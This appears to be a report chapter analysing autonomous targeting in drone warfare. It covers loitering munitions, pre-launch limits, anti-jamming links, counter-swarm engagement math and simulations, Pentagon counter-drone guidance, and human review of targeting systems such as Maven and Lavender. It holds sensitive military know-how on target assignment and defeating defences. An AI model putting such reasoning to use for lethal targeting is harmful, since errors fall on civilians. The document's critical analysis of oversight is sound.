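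There is less evidence for claims about another Russian drone, the MS001. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, the Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov says that the drone identifies targets, selects the most valuable one and adapts to changes. The drone's computer could run such software, but the account identifies no strike in which it did.

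The evidence on Ukraine's side concerns the Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites an unnamed defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes involved AI guidance and targeting. AI guidance and targeting could mean anything from following a lorry that an operator has marked to finding one without help. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War goes further in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), saying that the guidance lets the Hornet "independently select its target" once it is in Russian territory.

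The Hornet may therefore be able to select targets, but neither source says how often operators use that ability. Rozouvan's figure, for instance, doesn't show that machines chose thousands of targets. To establish that, investigators would need mission settings or flight records showing what the operator had marked, if anything, before the drone began its attack.

### The Swedish trial and Harpy

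In September 2026, several outlets reported that a drone had chosen its own target in a Swedish trial that January. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), BAE Systems' small ALMA drone flew over a test range using software from the Swedish company Scaleout. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it with explosives.

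People had defined the mission and its limits, and a user pressed a button to start it. The drone relied on a "human-drawn map", according to the headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. A pilot stood by but never took over. The trial showed that the drone could attack without instructions, but not how it would behave under jamming, because the radio link stayed up throughout.

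Someone had to decide beforehand what makes one vehicle more valuable than another, just as someone had to choose the weights in a jamming planner. The reports describe one successful attack and give no rate of missed or mistaken targets. BAE's press release about the three-day event didn't mention the strike.

Weapons that select a target after launch existed long before this trial. InternetUA cites Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition in service since the 1990s, which can find and attack radars whose locations were unknown at launch. Its user knows the search area and the kind of signal the weapon seeks, but not which radar it will hit.

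Harpy searches for radar transmissions, whereas ALMA's software searches for objects in images. A transmitting radar is in use at that moment, but a tank looks much the same whether its crew is fighting, has fled or is trying to surrender. A radar crew can also switch off its transmitter, which deprives a signal-seeking weapon of its guidance, at least for a while, but the crew of an armoured vehicle has no comparable way to stop software from recognising the vehicle in images.

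Despite its narrower task, Harpy can still attack the wrong target, because airports and civilian ships also use radars and the errors in identifying emitters described earlier apply here. It also can't determine from a signal who is standing next to the antenna. But people can describe a radar signal more exactly than "a valuable military vehicle", so the user of a signal-seeking weapon can better predict what it might attack.

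Scaleout's approach could make that prediction even harder. 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026) reports that the company can use new sensor data to adapt a model trained in the desert to a city within a day. Such rapid updates would help with the loss of accuracy in unfamiliar surroundings, but they would also leave very little time to test each version before a commander has to set limits for it.

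### Limits set before launch

When nobody can intervene during the attack, people control the weapon only through the limits they set beforehand. Commanders can restrict where it searches, how long it searches and what it searches for, and can specify conditions under which it must abort.

| Limit | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks outside a chosen zone, if the drone knows its position | Harm to civilians inside the zone, or attacks elsewhere after a navigation error |
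| Duration | Attacks based on very old information | Changes that happen within the time allowed |
| Target type | Attacks on objects that the software recognises as something else | Misidentification, or attacks on a vehicle of the right type whose crew has surrendered |
| Abort conditions | Attacks when the software detects a specified problem, such as losing the target | Attacks when the sensor misses the problem or nobody thought to specify it |

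Limits on a weapon's search area and duration work largely by reducing how many objects its software examines. Suppose the software has a 2% chance of mistaking any given civilian vehicle for a target, and that its errors are independent. If it examines 10 civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If it examines 50, the chance is 64%. A smaller area or a shorter search lowers this overall chance, but the software is still just as likely to mistake each vehicle it examines.

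The same limits therefore protect civilians much less in a town, where a square kilometre contains thousands of them, than on the open sea, where it may contain none for days. Commanders also need recent information about the area when they set the limits, and this is often hard to get where jamming is heaviest.

An area limit is only as reliable as the drone's navigation. If false satellite signals shift its estimated position by a kilometre, the drone may stay inside the boundary on its internal map while searching outside the real one. It can check its position by comparing the ground with stored images, though snow or destruction can change how the ground looks. A sensible rule is to abort the attack when the two position estimates disagree.

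Some safeguards stop working when the radio link is jammed. Sweden has bought an attack drone with a remote self-destruct function, according to Army Technology (2026). An operator can use it to stop an attack if the target turns out to be wrong, but only if the command gets through. Under jamming, the drone needs an onboard abort rule, such as a timer.

Limits also don't correct a bad decision by the person who sets them. In Zaporizhzhia, even with a tighter search area around the petrol station, the drone would still have flown into a city full of civilians.

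### Keeping the operator connected

An operator can keep control of a weapon despite jamming if its link is very hard to jam. Some drones unwind an optical fibre behind them as they fly, which carries commands one way and video the other. A radio jammer has no effect on the light inside the fibre, so the operator can keep watching until impact, and a person still chooses the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* lists fibre-optic drones among the weapons Russia has used against Ukrainian supply routes. Ukraine faces the same jamming problem and has also fielded them.

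A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable has to carry the whole spool, which leaves less capacity for batteries or explosives, and it can't fly farther than the fibre reaches. The fibre adds to the price of every one-way flight. It can also snag on trees or break, and the drone then loses its link and needs a rule for what to do next. Strands left across a field may help an opponent find the launch site.

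Designers can also make radio links harder to jam. Directional antennas concentrate the signal where it is needed, and relay aircraft shorten the distance it has to travel. Another method spreads each bit of data over a wider range of frequencies than it needs. Spreading it over 100 times the usual range can offset the hundredfold advantage of the nearby jammer in the earlier example. But if the available range of frequencies is fixed, the link then carries only a hundredth as much data.

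Jamming can leave a radio link too slow for live video but still able to carry a command to stop, which needs only a few bits. Designers who treat the link as either working or lost miss the option of keeping a slow, robust channel for cancelling an attack after the video has failed. The operator would no longer see the target but could still act on news from elsewhere, such as a ceasefire or a report that friendly troops had reached the area.

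Some reasons for autonomy remain even with better links. Transmitting can give away an operator's position and makes a drone easier to detect. According to DroneXL, none of the roughly half a dozen drones in the Zaporizhzhia wave was transmitting. Operators are also expensive to train, and software that needs less of their attention lets an army launch more drones.

The military case for letting software choose what to hit is strongest for moving targets far behind the front, where fibre-optic cables can't reach and preset coordinates soon go out of date. Fixed targets, such as fuel depots, seldom require it. Even at long range, people apparently keep control when they consider a target important enough. Rozouvan relays a report by the state news agency Tass, in which a Russian security source said that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia follow preset routes, but some sent against high-value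 targets remain under active control.

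## How defences against drone swarms divide the work between people and machines

Software that handles navigation and steering lets an army launch more drones with the same number of operators. The defending crew then has to identify more objects and make more decisions about them in the same few minutes. The more drones arrive together and the faster they fly, the more of those decisions the crew needs to hand to software, but how many it can safely hand over depends on what else is in the sky.

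### Swarms and salvoes

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a commentary from a Ukrainian defence news site, reserves the word "swarm" for a group of autonomous systems that perform a common mission with limited human control. The drones exchange information in flight and share out the targets again after losses. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likewise told The Cipher Brief that drones in a swarm would coordinate their behaviour without any human involved. News reports often call any large drone attack a swarm, but a hundred drones flying preset routes are a large salvo, even if they all take off at once. Planners can time the routes so that the drones seem to cooperate, although they never communicate.

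By this definition, Russia's mass attacks are salvoes rather than swarms. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's electronic warfare chief, said in July 2026 that Russian forces "have not realised this capability yet" (Rozouvan, *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*). Russia tries to launch hundreds of drones at once, but after flying 200 kilometres they reach the target area at different times, which gives the defenders time to react. According to Militarnyi, Russia also mixes in decoys so that Ukraine uses up interceptors on drones without warheads.

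Ukraine has used something closer to a swarm. To Vima's *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025, describes attacks on trenches by one reconnaissance drone and two small bombers. An operator sets the search area and gives the command to engage. The reconnaissance drone maps a route, and the drones determine which will release its bombs and when. Each mission takes three people instead of nine. The software comes from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. One officer's unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and other units had flown as many as eight together.

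Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Both writers help to develop such systems, and "supported" could include flights on which the software only helped a single drone to navigate. Pavlenko, by contrast, called swarming software "not combat proven yet". They disagree partly because Pavlenko's definition requires drones to strike without an operator's involvement, whereas Swarmer says that a person makes the final decision to attack. Small teams of cooperating drones and very large salvoes have both been used in Ukraine, but there is no public evidence of a cooperating swarm of hundreds.

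One operator can also manage many drones that don't cooperate with each other. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo flights in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes that avoid collisions. The operator flies each drone by hand only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

A salvo is more predictable for a defender than a swarm because if a crew shoots down one drone, the others stay on their routes. A swarm may send a replacement to the same target, so the defence has to recalculate after every hit. But a swarm needs links between its drones, and these can fail. At one stage, Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network.

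### Seven steps in a few minutes

*Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a CNAS study of American drone defences, describes a sequence of decisions that crews usually have to make within minutes. Detection is often the hardest step, because small drones fly slowly and most air-defence radars are optimised for fast, high-flying jets. The table divides the work into slightly more steps than the study does.

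| Step | What software can do | What a person can do | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Search sensor readings for objects | Set the alarm threshold | A low, slow drone stays hidden among ground echoes |
| Classify | Label each track | Check flight plans, ask other units | A light aircraft gets a hostile label |
| Rank threats | Estimate time to impact and likely damage | Decide what most needs protecting | A decoy ranks above an armed drone |
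| Assign effectors | Match weapons to drones | Hold back scarce missiles | Two guns fire at one drone and none at another |
| Authorise | Block shots that break preset limits | Approve, refuse or set the limits | Approval arrives too late |
| Engage | Aim and fire | Halt the attack | The shot misses and lands elsewhere |
| Assess | Check whether the track has changed | Order another shot | A damaged drone counts as destroyed |

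A mistake in the last step can cause casualties. In October 2023, two drones attacked al-Asad Airbase in Iraq. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, American forces shot down one and damaged the other, which still got through and injured several soldiers.

Most arguments about human control concern the authorisation step, but an operator who joins at that step depends on everything the software has already done. The operator can't approve a shot at a drone the software never listed. If the tracker has swapped two tracks, the operator may approve an attack on one object and the weapon may fire at another.

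### The time budget

Suppose a defence detects several drones at once, 3 kilometres away and flying towards it at 50 metres a second. It has 60 seconds. If a single effector needs 10 seconds for a person to approve each target and 5 seconds to act, it can handle 4 drones. If approval takes 1 second, it can handle 10. In general, the number is

N = distance ÷ (speed × (approval time + action time))

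rounded down to a whole number. The example is generous to the defence. It assumes that every shot works, that the software identifies each drone instantly and that the effector needs no time to turn, reload or check the result. It also allows the last drone to come all the way to the effector. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which builds on the one above it.

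| Situation | Drones handled with 10-second approval | Drones handled with 1-second approval |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 10 |
| Identification uses up the first 15 seconds | 3 | 7 |
| Drones fly three times as fast | 1 | 3 |
| Each shot has a 70% chance of success | 2.8 on average | 7 on average |
| Operator approves the next target while the effector acts | 5 | 11 |
| Same overlap, with a second effector | 5 | 22 |

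In the last row, a second gun adds nothing when each approval takes 10 seconds, because one operator can approve only five targets early enough for an effector to act. To improve, the defence would need a second operator or a faster form of approval. With 1-second approvals, the second gun doubles the result.

A person can press a button within a second but can hardly examine a track in that time, so approving a target that quickly skips most of the checking that approval is supposed to provide. Earlier detection leaves more time for those checks. If the same sensors found the drones at 6 kilometres, the operator could spend 10 seconds on each of eight targets.

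Operators also have more time to approve each engagement when drones arrive one after another than when they arrive together. According to Pavlenko, Russian salvoes spread out on the way, which makes human approval easier. A swarm that could coordinate its drones to arrive at the same time would remove this advantage.

### Approving a target, a group or a period

An operator can approve a group of drones marked on the display, or authorise the defence to engage anything that fits a profile during a set period, instead of approving each drone separately. The figures below use the original example, with one effector and a 10-second decision.

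| What the person approves | Drones handled in 60 seconds | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each target | 4 | Drones get through while others wait for approval |
| A group | 10 | One wrongly labelled object in the group shares its fate |
| A period, agreed before the attack | 12 | An aircraft enters the area after the decision |

Approving the drones as a group takes 10 seconds and leaves 50 seconds for shooting, which is enough for ten shots. Approving each drone separately, at 1 second each, also allows ten shots. The group decision is probably the better use of the operator's time, because 10 seconds is enough to notice that one track is much higher than the rest or has come from the direction of an airport.

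Approving targets as a group works only if the group stays fixed. If the software can add new tracks after approval, the operator has in effect approved a period of engagement rather than specific targets. Under the American directive, adding tracks this way would also make a semi-autonomous weapon an autonomous one.

Commanders can combine these methods, for example by requiring approval for each target until more than five drones appear and then switching to a timed authorisation. But an attacker who discovers such a rule can send cheap decoys first, so that operators are no longer approving each target when the real attack arrives. It would be safer for a person to make the switch, and for the authorisation to expire after a minute or two unless someone renews it.

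### Matching weapons to drones

Ranking threats and assigning effectors together form a mathematical problem. The software looks for the assignment with the lowest expected damage:

Expected damage = Σⱼ vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − xᵢⱼpᵢⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the damage drone j will do if it gets through, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that effector i will stop it. The value of xᵢⱼ is 1 if the software assigns effector i to drone j and 0 if it doesn't. The product is the chance that all the effectors assigned to a drone fail, assuming they fail independently, and the sum adds up the damage from all the drones. Each effector can engage only one drone at a time.

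Say drone A would do 10 units of damage and drone B, which is faster, would do 6. A gun has a 90% chance of stopping A and an 80% chance of stopping B. An interceptor drone has an 80% chance of stopping A but only a 10% chance of stopping B.

| Assignment | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| Gun at A, interceptor at B | 10 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.9 = 6.4 |
| Interceptor at A, gun at B | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.2 = 3.2 |
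| Both at A | 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 6 = 6.2 |
| Both at B | 10 + 6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 11.1 |

In a case small enough to work out by hand, sending the best weapon against the most dangerous drone can double the expected damage compared with the best assignment. With 4 weapons and 50 drones, however, there are 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible assignments, and the best one changes as the drones move.

People choose the damage values, as they do the weights in a jamming planner. They make a moral and military judgement when they decide whether a radar counts for more than a block of flats, and the software will apply that judgement in every attack. The formula also assumes that every track is hostile and that no shot will harm bystanders. Engineers could add a penalty for each shot's expected harm to bystanders, accounting for the chance that the target is not a drone, and the best assignment would then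 sometimes be to hold fire.

### What the simulations found

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) describes software trained to choose targets for 4 effectors facing 50 explosive drones. The drones threatened three zones with values of 2, 5 and 10. Each time a drone hit a zone, the software lost points equal to the zone's value multiplied by the drone's explosive power. Its input data was imperfect, and it recognised a medium-sized explosive charge correctly only 40% of the time.

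The baseline was a hand-written rule that ranked drones by explosive power, distance from the zones and the value of those zones. Across 500 simulated attacks, average damage was 52.14% of the maximum possible with the rule and 40.70% with the learned policy. The learned policy kept the effectors locked onto targets 67% of the time, compared with 53% for the rule.

That is a useful gain, but the rule was a fairly weak baseline. Its score left out where each effector was pointing, although turning towards a new target takes time and the learned policy received that information. A better rule might have closed part of the gap. The simulated drones also followed fixed paths, and none were decoys.

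Palmas presents the software as decision support, with a person approving or changing its recommendations. The simulation included no such person, so its results show how the software performs alone. At the distances simulated, an operator would have had little time to act. The fastest drones could fly from their starting point to the centre of the nearest zones in about four seconds, so an operator who took 10 seconds over each decision would have approved nothing before they arrived.

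In the MIT Lincoln Laboratory report *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, Allen (2026) studied interceptor drones instead of fixed weapons. In each trial, 10 to 16 interceptors defended 4 to 8 sites against 8 to 12 intruders. The defence succeeded only if it stopped every intruder.

The simplest method sent each interceptor after the nearest intruder. A second method, called coverage-aware, gave 1 point for the first interceptor sent against an intruder, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third, and subtracted up to 0.25 for distance. A first interceptor therefore always scored at least 0.75 and a second at most 0.1, so the software assigned one interceptor to every intruder before assigning a second to any. The third method added game theory to plan the interceptors' routes, assuming the intruders would respond in the way that served them best, and it could change the initial pairings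 as the chase developed.

| Method | Complete defence, intruders fly steadily | Complete defence, intruders make evasive turns |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest intruder | 15.7% | 14.6% |
| Coverage-aware | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| Game theory | 96.6% | 96.8% |

The nearest-intruder method stopped 80.2% of evasive intruders, but it stopped every intruder in only 14.6% of trials. If each of 10 intruders independently had an 80.2% chance of being stopped, all 10 would be stopped in about 11% of trials (0.802¹⁰), which is roughly consistent with the observed rate.

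Nearly all of the improvement came from simply covering every intruder. Game theory added 2.2 percentage points against evasive intruders, and Allen estimates a 99.9% probability that this advantage is real within the simulation. Against steady intruders, the advantage was smaller, and the probability that it was real was 85.8%.

The simulation gave the defenders several advantages that real crews lack. They knew the position of every drone at all times and could always communicate. They were also faster than the intruders, which turned on a prearranged schedule and never reacted to an interceptor. The simulation ignored altitude and, to save computing time, counted an intruder as intercepted while the interceptor was still some distance away, roughly 75 metres in a typical chase from behind. A central planner assigned the targets without waiting for anyone's approval. More realistic tests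 may well produce the same ranking of the three methods, but the percentages would probably change.

Mutzari, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks*, considered an attacker who studies the defence beforehand. Their software positions defending drones partly at random, using probabilities chosen to leave no easy gap. On maps of 80 cities, it protected more than simpler rules that pursued the best immediate gain. Because the positions are partly random, even the defence's commander can't know in advance where a particular drone will be, but the commander can check the probabilities and the value assigned to each neighbourhood.

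### Comparing the effectors

The assignment also depends on which weapons are available. Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that no single weapon can stop all drones and recommend several layers of defence.

| Effector | Cost per shot | Targets at once | Relies on the drone's radio link? | Danger to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | Low | One | No | Stray shells, falling wreckage |
| Missile | High, sometimes millions of dollars | One per missile | No | Falling wreckage, pursuit of the wrong aircraft |
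| Interceptor drone | Usually much lower than a missile | One per interceptor | No | Falling wreckage from both drones |
| Jammer | Very low | Many | Yes, unless it disrupts satellite navigation | Lost phone, radio and navigation signals; drones that come down out of control |
| Laser | Low | One, for as long as the beam must stay on it | No | Eye injuries, aircraft beyond the target, falling wreckage |
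| Microwave beam | Very low | Many, if they are in the beam | No | Damage to other electronics, falling drones |

The decision to fire a missile is the clearest example of one that depends on more than the current target. CUAS Hub's *Think tank warns US is unprepared for mass drone threats* notes that American troops have at times fired interceptors costing millions at cheap drones. The expense can still be justified if the drone would have hit a crowded barracks. Running out of missiles is the larger problem, and Pettyjohn and Campbell report that repeated attacks in the Middle East depleted American stocks. Software that accounts only for the drones now in view will fire missiles too freely, so someone has to estimate what later attacks may bring.

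Jamming is cheap and can affect many drones, but it achieves less as attackers come to depend less on radio links and satellite navigation.

Microwave weapons avoid this weakness because they attack the drone's circuits instead of its link. *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm* (Ruitenberg, 2025) describes a British Army trial in Wales in which soldiers used one to bring down two swarms in a single engagement. The weapon stopped more than 100 drones across all the trials. The government estimated its cost at 10 pence a shot and its range at up to 1 kilometre, and said it also worked on drones that jammers couldn't stop.

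The trial showed that one beam can disable several drones almost at once, which no gun can do. It didn't establish how well the weapon would protect a base in war. The government's figures don't include the number of drones that survived, and the drones in the "swarm" may not have cooperated with each other. A drone flying at 50 metres a second would cross the weapon's maximum range in 20 seconds. The price of 10 pence a shot excludes development, on which Britain had spent more than £40 million.

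Five months later, Pettyjohn and Campbell still rated high-power microwaves as the technology most capable of defeating swarms. They also warned that the Pentagon was creating false confidence by testing counter-drone prototypes against unrealistic imitations of enemy drones and by running low-fidelity tests of electromagnetic weapons.

Microwave weapons also change what an operator can approve, because the beam puts everything electronic inside it at risk. The operator can't authorise an attack on three drones and spare a fourth flying between them, so approval always covers a whole volume of air.

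The evidence from combat is much stronger for interceptor drones. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, report that Ukrainian interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May 2026. In one week that month, Russia launched 2,500 drones. It then turned to jet-powered models, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine shot down fell. Speed had become one of the defenders' main problems within months of the interceptors' success. Allen's simulation excluded intruders faster than the interceptors because its simple physics couldn't represent high-speed collisions. Faster drones make each shot less likely to succeed. They also leave less time to decide, which strengthens the case for automatic approval.

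### Why defensive autonomy meets less resistance

Many people who would object to a machine choosing which soldiers to attack accept one that shoots down missiles and drones. The January 2023 version of the American directive reflects this by exempting operator-supervised weapons from senior-level review if they select only objects as targets and defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or saturating attacks.

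There are good reasons for the difference. Destroying a drone kills nobody on board, while letting it through may kill many people. The crew often has too little time to approve each shot. A defence also guards a known place, so its commander can learn what normally flies there, whereas a weapon searching for targets 100 kilometres away may encounter almost anything. Drones also can't surrender, so the software doesn't have to recognise surrender, which is one of the judgements it is least able to make.

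All of this assumes that the object is uncrewed. Few other things fly as fast and as low as a sea-skimming missile, but many helicopters and light aeroplanes fly at 180 kilometres an hour, the speed of the drones in the time-budget example. A speed limit in the target profile therefore protects crewed aircraft much less than it does in a ship's defence against missiles. The next section examines accidents in which air-defence crews shot down friendly jets and an airliner. Even a defence that only jams can disrupt the navigation of passing airliners.

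The argument is weaker over cities, because a drone shot down above a residential street may drop its explosives there. Palmas's and Allen's simulations both ignored what happened to a drone after the defence stopped it, so software trained in them would not learn to intercept drones above fields rather than streets. A commander can account for this by marking areas where the defence should fire early, late or not at all. Holding fire is also risky, because the drone may be heading for a hospital. Someone has to compare the two risks before the attack, using a map of where people live.

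The assignment formula works just as well if the objects are lorries, and only the list of targets and the damage values need to change. Mutzari and colleagues mention that their model of drone defence also applies to coordinated attackers who travel by road, where vehicles usually have people in them. The way software is used can also change quickly in practice. According to To Vima, Ukrainian forces first used Swarmer's software to lay mines and later to attack soldiers, equipment and infrastructure.

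The tracking, ranking and assignment functions of a counter-drone system can easily be reused against ground targets, and an interceptor drone can in principle dive at something on the ground. Other parts are harder to reuse, since a classifier trained on drones against the sky won't recognise lorries under trees, and a fixed gun can't move to search for them. Acceptance of a defensive system should therefore apply only to a particular use, set of targets and place, and a change in any of these should require a new decision.

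Automatic fire is easiest to justify on a ship at sea or at a remote base with closed airspace, when too many drones attack for the crew to approve each target individually. Using the same software in the same mode would be much harder to justify at a city airport, where there are aircraft and homes nearby.

### The Pentagon's guidance of November 2026

The United States is now moving towards faster deployment at home, where those complications are common. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 28 September in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to speed up approval of counter-drone systems by removing delays over radio frequencies, safety reviews and permission to connect equipment to military networks. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) adds that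 officials may grant conditional or temporary approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. If an authority doesn't act within 30 days, the applicant notifies Hegseth's office.

Hegseth then issued a corrected version dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that it tells officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's drone defences. The corrections remove references to a deputy general counsel who would have helped coordinate a review before fielding, and send completed legal reviews to the department's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

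Recording the harm caused by delay is reasonable, since a base that waits months for a jammer is undefended in the meantime. But an official who must report every refusal, and not the risks of approval, has a reason to approve doubtful requests. The guidance also stops the armed services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. For software, the effect of this rule depends heavily on what counts as material. A retrained classifier should count as a material change because it can make different mistakes.

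In Vincent's account, the November memorandum concerns permission to buy, field and employ these systems. It doesn't specify whether an operator must approve firing on each drone, on a group of drones, or for a set period. A base could receive its equipment within weeks under the new rules and still require a person to authorise every shot.

Civil aviation has a separate safeguard. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that five departments announced an agreement on 9 November under which the Federal Aviation Administration will quickly assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems, recommend ways to reduce the risk and restrict airspace if it thinks more protection is needed. The departments haven't published the agreement itself. In the announcement, Hegseth said that work on the southern border had shown that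 high-energy lasers could operate "rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation". Closing the airspace would make that easier, and would also remove most of the crewed aircraft that an automatic defence might mistake for drones.

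## How well people check what a machine proposes

A crew defending a base against drones may have only seconds to approve a shot. Armed forces also use decision-support systems, which search through intelligence and propose people or places to attack. Operators should have more time to check these proposals, because the systems are used hours or days before an attack.

A person who reviews these proposals can make two kinds of error. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to overrule a machine despite good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgement.

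### Maven, Gospel and Lavender

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main targeting software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 partly because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The American company Palantir now builds the system.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how computer-vision models scan live video and satellite images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. In the same program, a user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. A language model answers questions and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. That model has been Anthropic's Claude, though the Pentagon moved to replace it in 2026 after a contract dispute. Defense One (2026) cautions against overstating Claude's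 role, since it is only one part of Maven. But the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reports that unnamed sources told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude together had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, with coordinates and priorities.

In Gaza, Israel has used Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings, tunnels and other sites as targets, and Lavender, which scores people. Most of what the public knows about them comes from journalists' interviews with unnamed insiders. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* relied on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence for its account of Gospel. For the same magazine's *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The Washington Post later spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

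| | Maven | Gospel | Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Satellite and drone images, radar signals, communications; 179 data sources in 2024 | Intercepted communications, satellite images, social networks | Phone records, contacts, chat groups, changes of address |
| Output | Possible targets, priorities, suggested weapons and units | Sites to attack | A score from 1 to 100 for how likely a person is to be a militant |
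| Reported volume | Helped to strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran | 100 new targets a day in 2021 | Up to 37,000 people marked |
| Reported review time | None published | 3 minutes to 5 hours | About 20 seconds in one account, 3 minutes to 5 hours in another |
| Main sources | Officials, Palantir, journalists | A former army chief, unnamed insiders | Unnamed insiders |
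| Military's reply | People always make the final decision | An officer must approve each recommendation | It is a database, and analysts must examine each target independently |

The figures for Maven count strikes and show little about how carefully anyone reviewed them. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but planners could have prepared many of them before the war, and several officers can work at once. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, and that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that people always decide whether to strike, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. His statement doesn't include the share of proposals those people rejected, which would be a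 first indication of whether the review was more than a formality.

On the first day of the war on Iran, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a preliminary military assessment that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology, and it is unclear whether AI played a part. If the assessment is right, a reviewer who checked the target against the same maps would not have found the error, whether or not AI had proposed the target.

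### The dispute over Lavender

Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks that Lavender probably learns from a list of people the army already believes to be militants, then searches the rest of the population for people who resemble them. A person's score could rise if they belonged to a chat group with a suspected militant, or if they often changed phones or addresses. People in a war zone have many innocent reasons to do these things. One of Abraham's sources said the training data had included civil defence workers, which would make the software more likely to mark other civilians with similar patterns of communication.

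Officers decide how high a score makes someone a potential target. According to Abraham's sources, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's selections about two weeks into the war and judged 90% of them correct. It then let officers adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, the software would have marked 3,700 of them wrongly. The true number could be much higher or lower, because the officers kept moving the threshold and an error rate measured at one threshold doesn't apply at another. One officer recalled lowering it on days when they ran short of targets.

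The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account, calling the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denying that it uses AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. That denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation, described by Human Rights Watch, in which the head of AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit explained a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The IDF also says its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. Such a rule may well exist, but Abraham's sources say officers didn't have to follow it for junior militants.

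One officer told Abraham of spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The Washington Post's sources said that checks took between three minutes and five hours for the two systems. They also said that at the start of the war the army cut the human intelligence required to support each of Lavender's predictions from two pieces to one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the Post's investigation in concluding that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. But one of the Post's sources said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which supports Abraham's account. The most likely explanation is that practice varied between units and over time.

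The time spent checking each name greatly affects the total workload. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre early in the war. If all 300 divided 37,000 names among themselves, they would need 41 minutes at 20 seconds a name, about six hours at three minutes a name, and 51 twelve-hour days at five hours a name.

Fortune (2024) could not verify the claims about Lavender. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that nobody can fully verify them without access to the army's systems. The accounts do agree that checking decreased when commanders wanted more targets.

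### What weak review costs

Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the wrong ones approve the other 40, while reviewers who catch 20% approve 80. Reviewers also reject some sound proposals, and the table includes illustrative rates for these mistaken rejections.

| Type of review | Wrong proposals approved | Sound proposals rejected | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
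|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Catches 20% of wrong proposals, rejects 2% of sound ones | 80 | 18 | 8.3% |
| Catches 60% of wrong proposals, rejects 10% of sound ones | 40 | 90 | 4.7% |
| Catches 60% of wrong proposals, rejects 40% of sound ones | 40 | 360 | 6.9% |
| Rejects half of all proposals at random | 50 | 450 | 10% |

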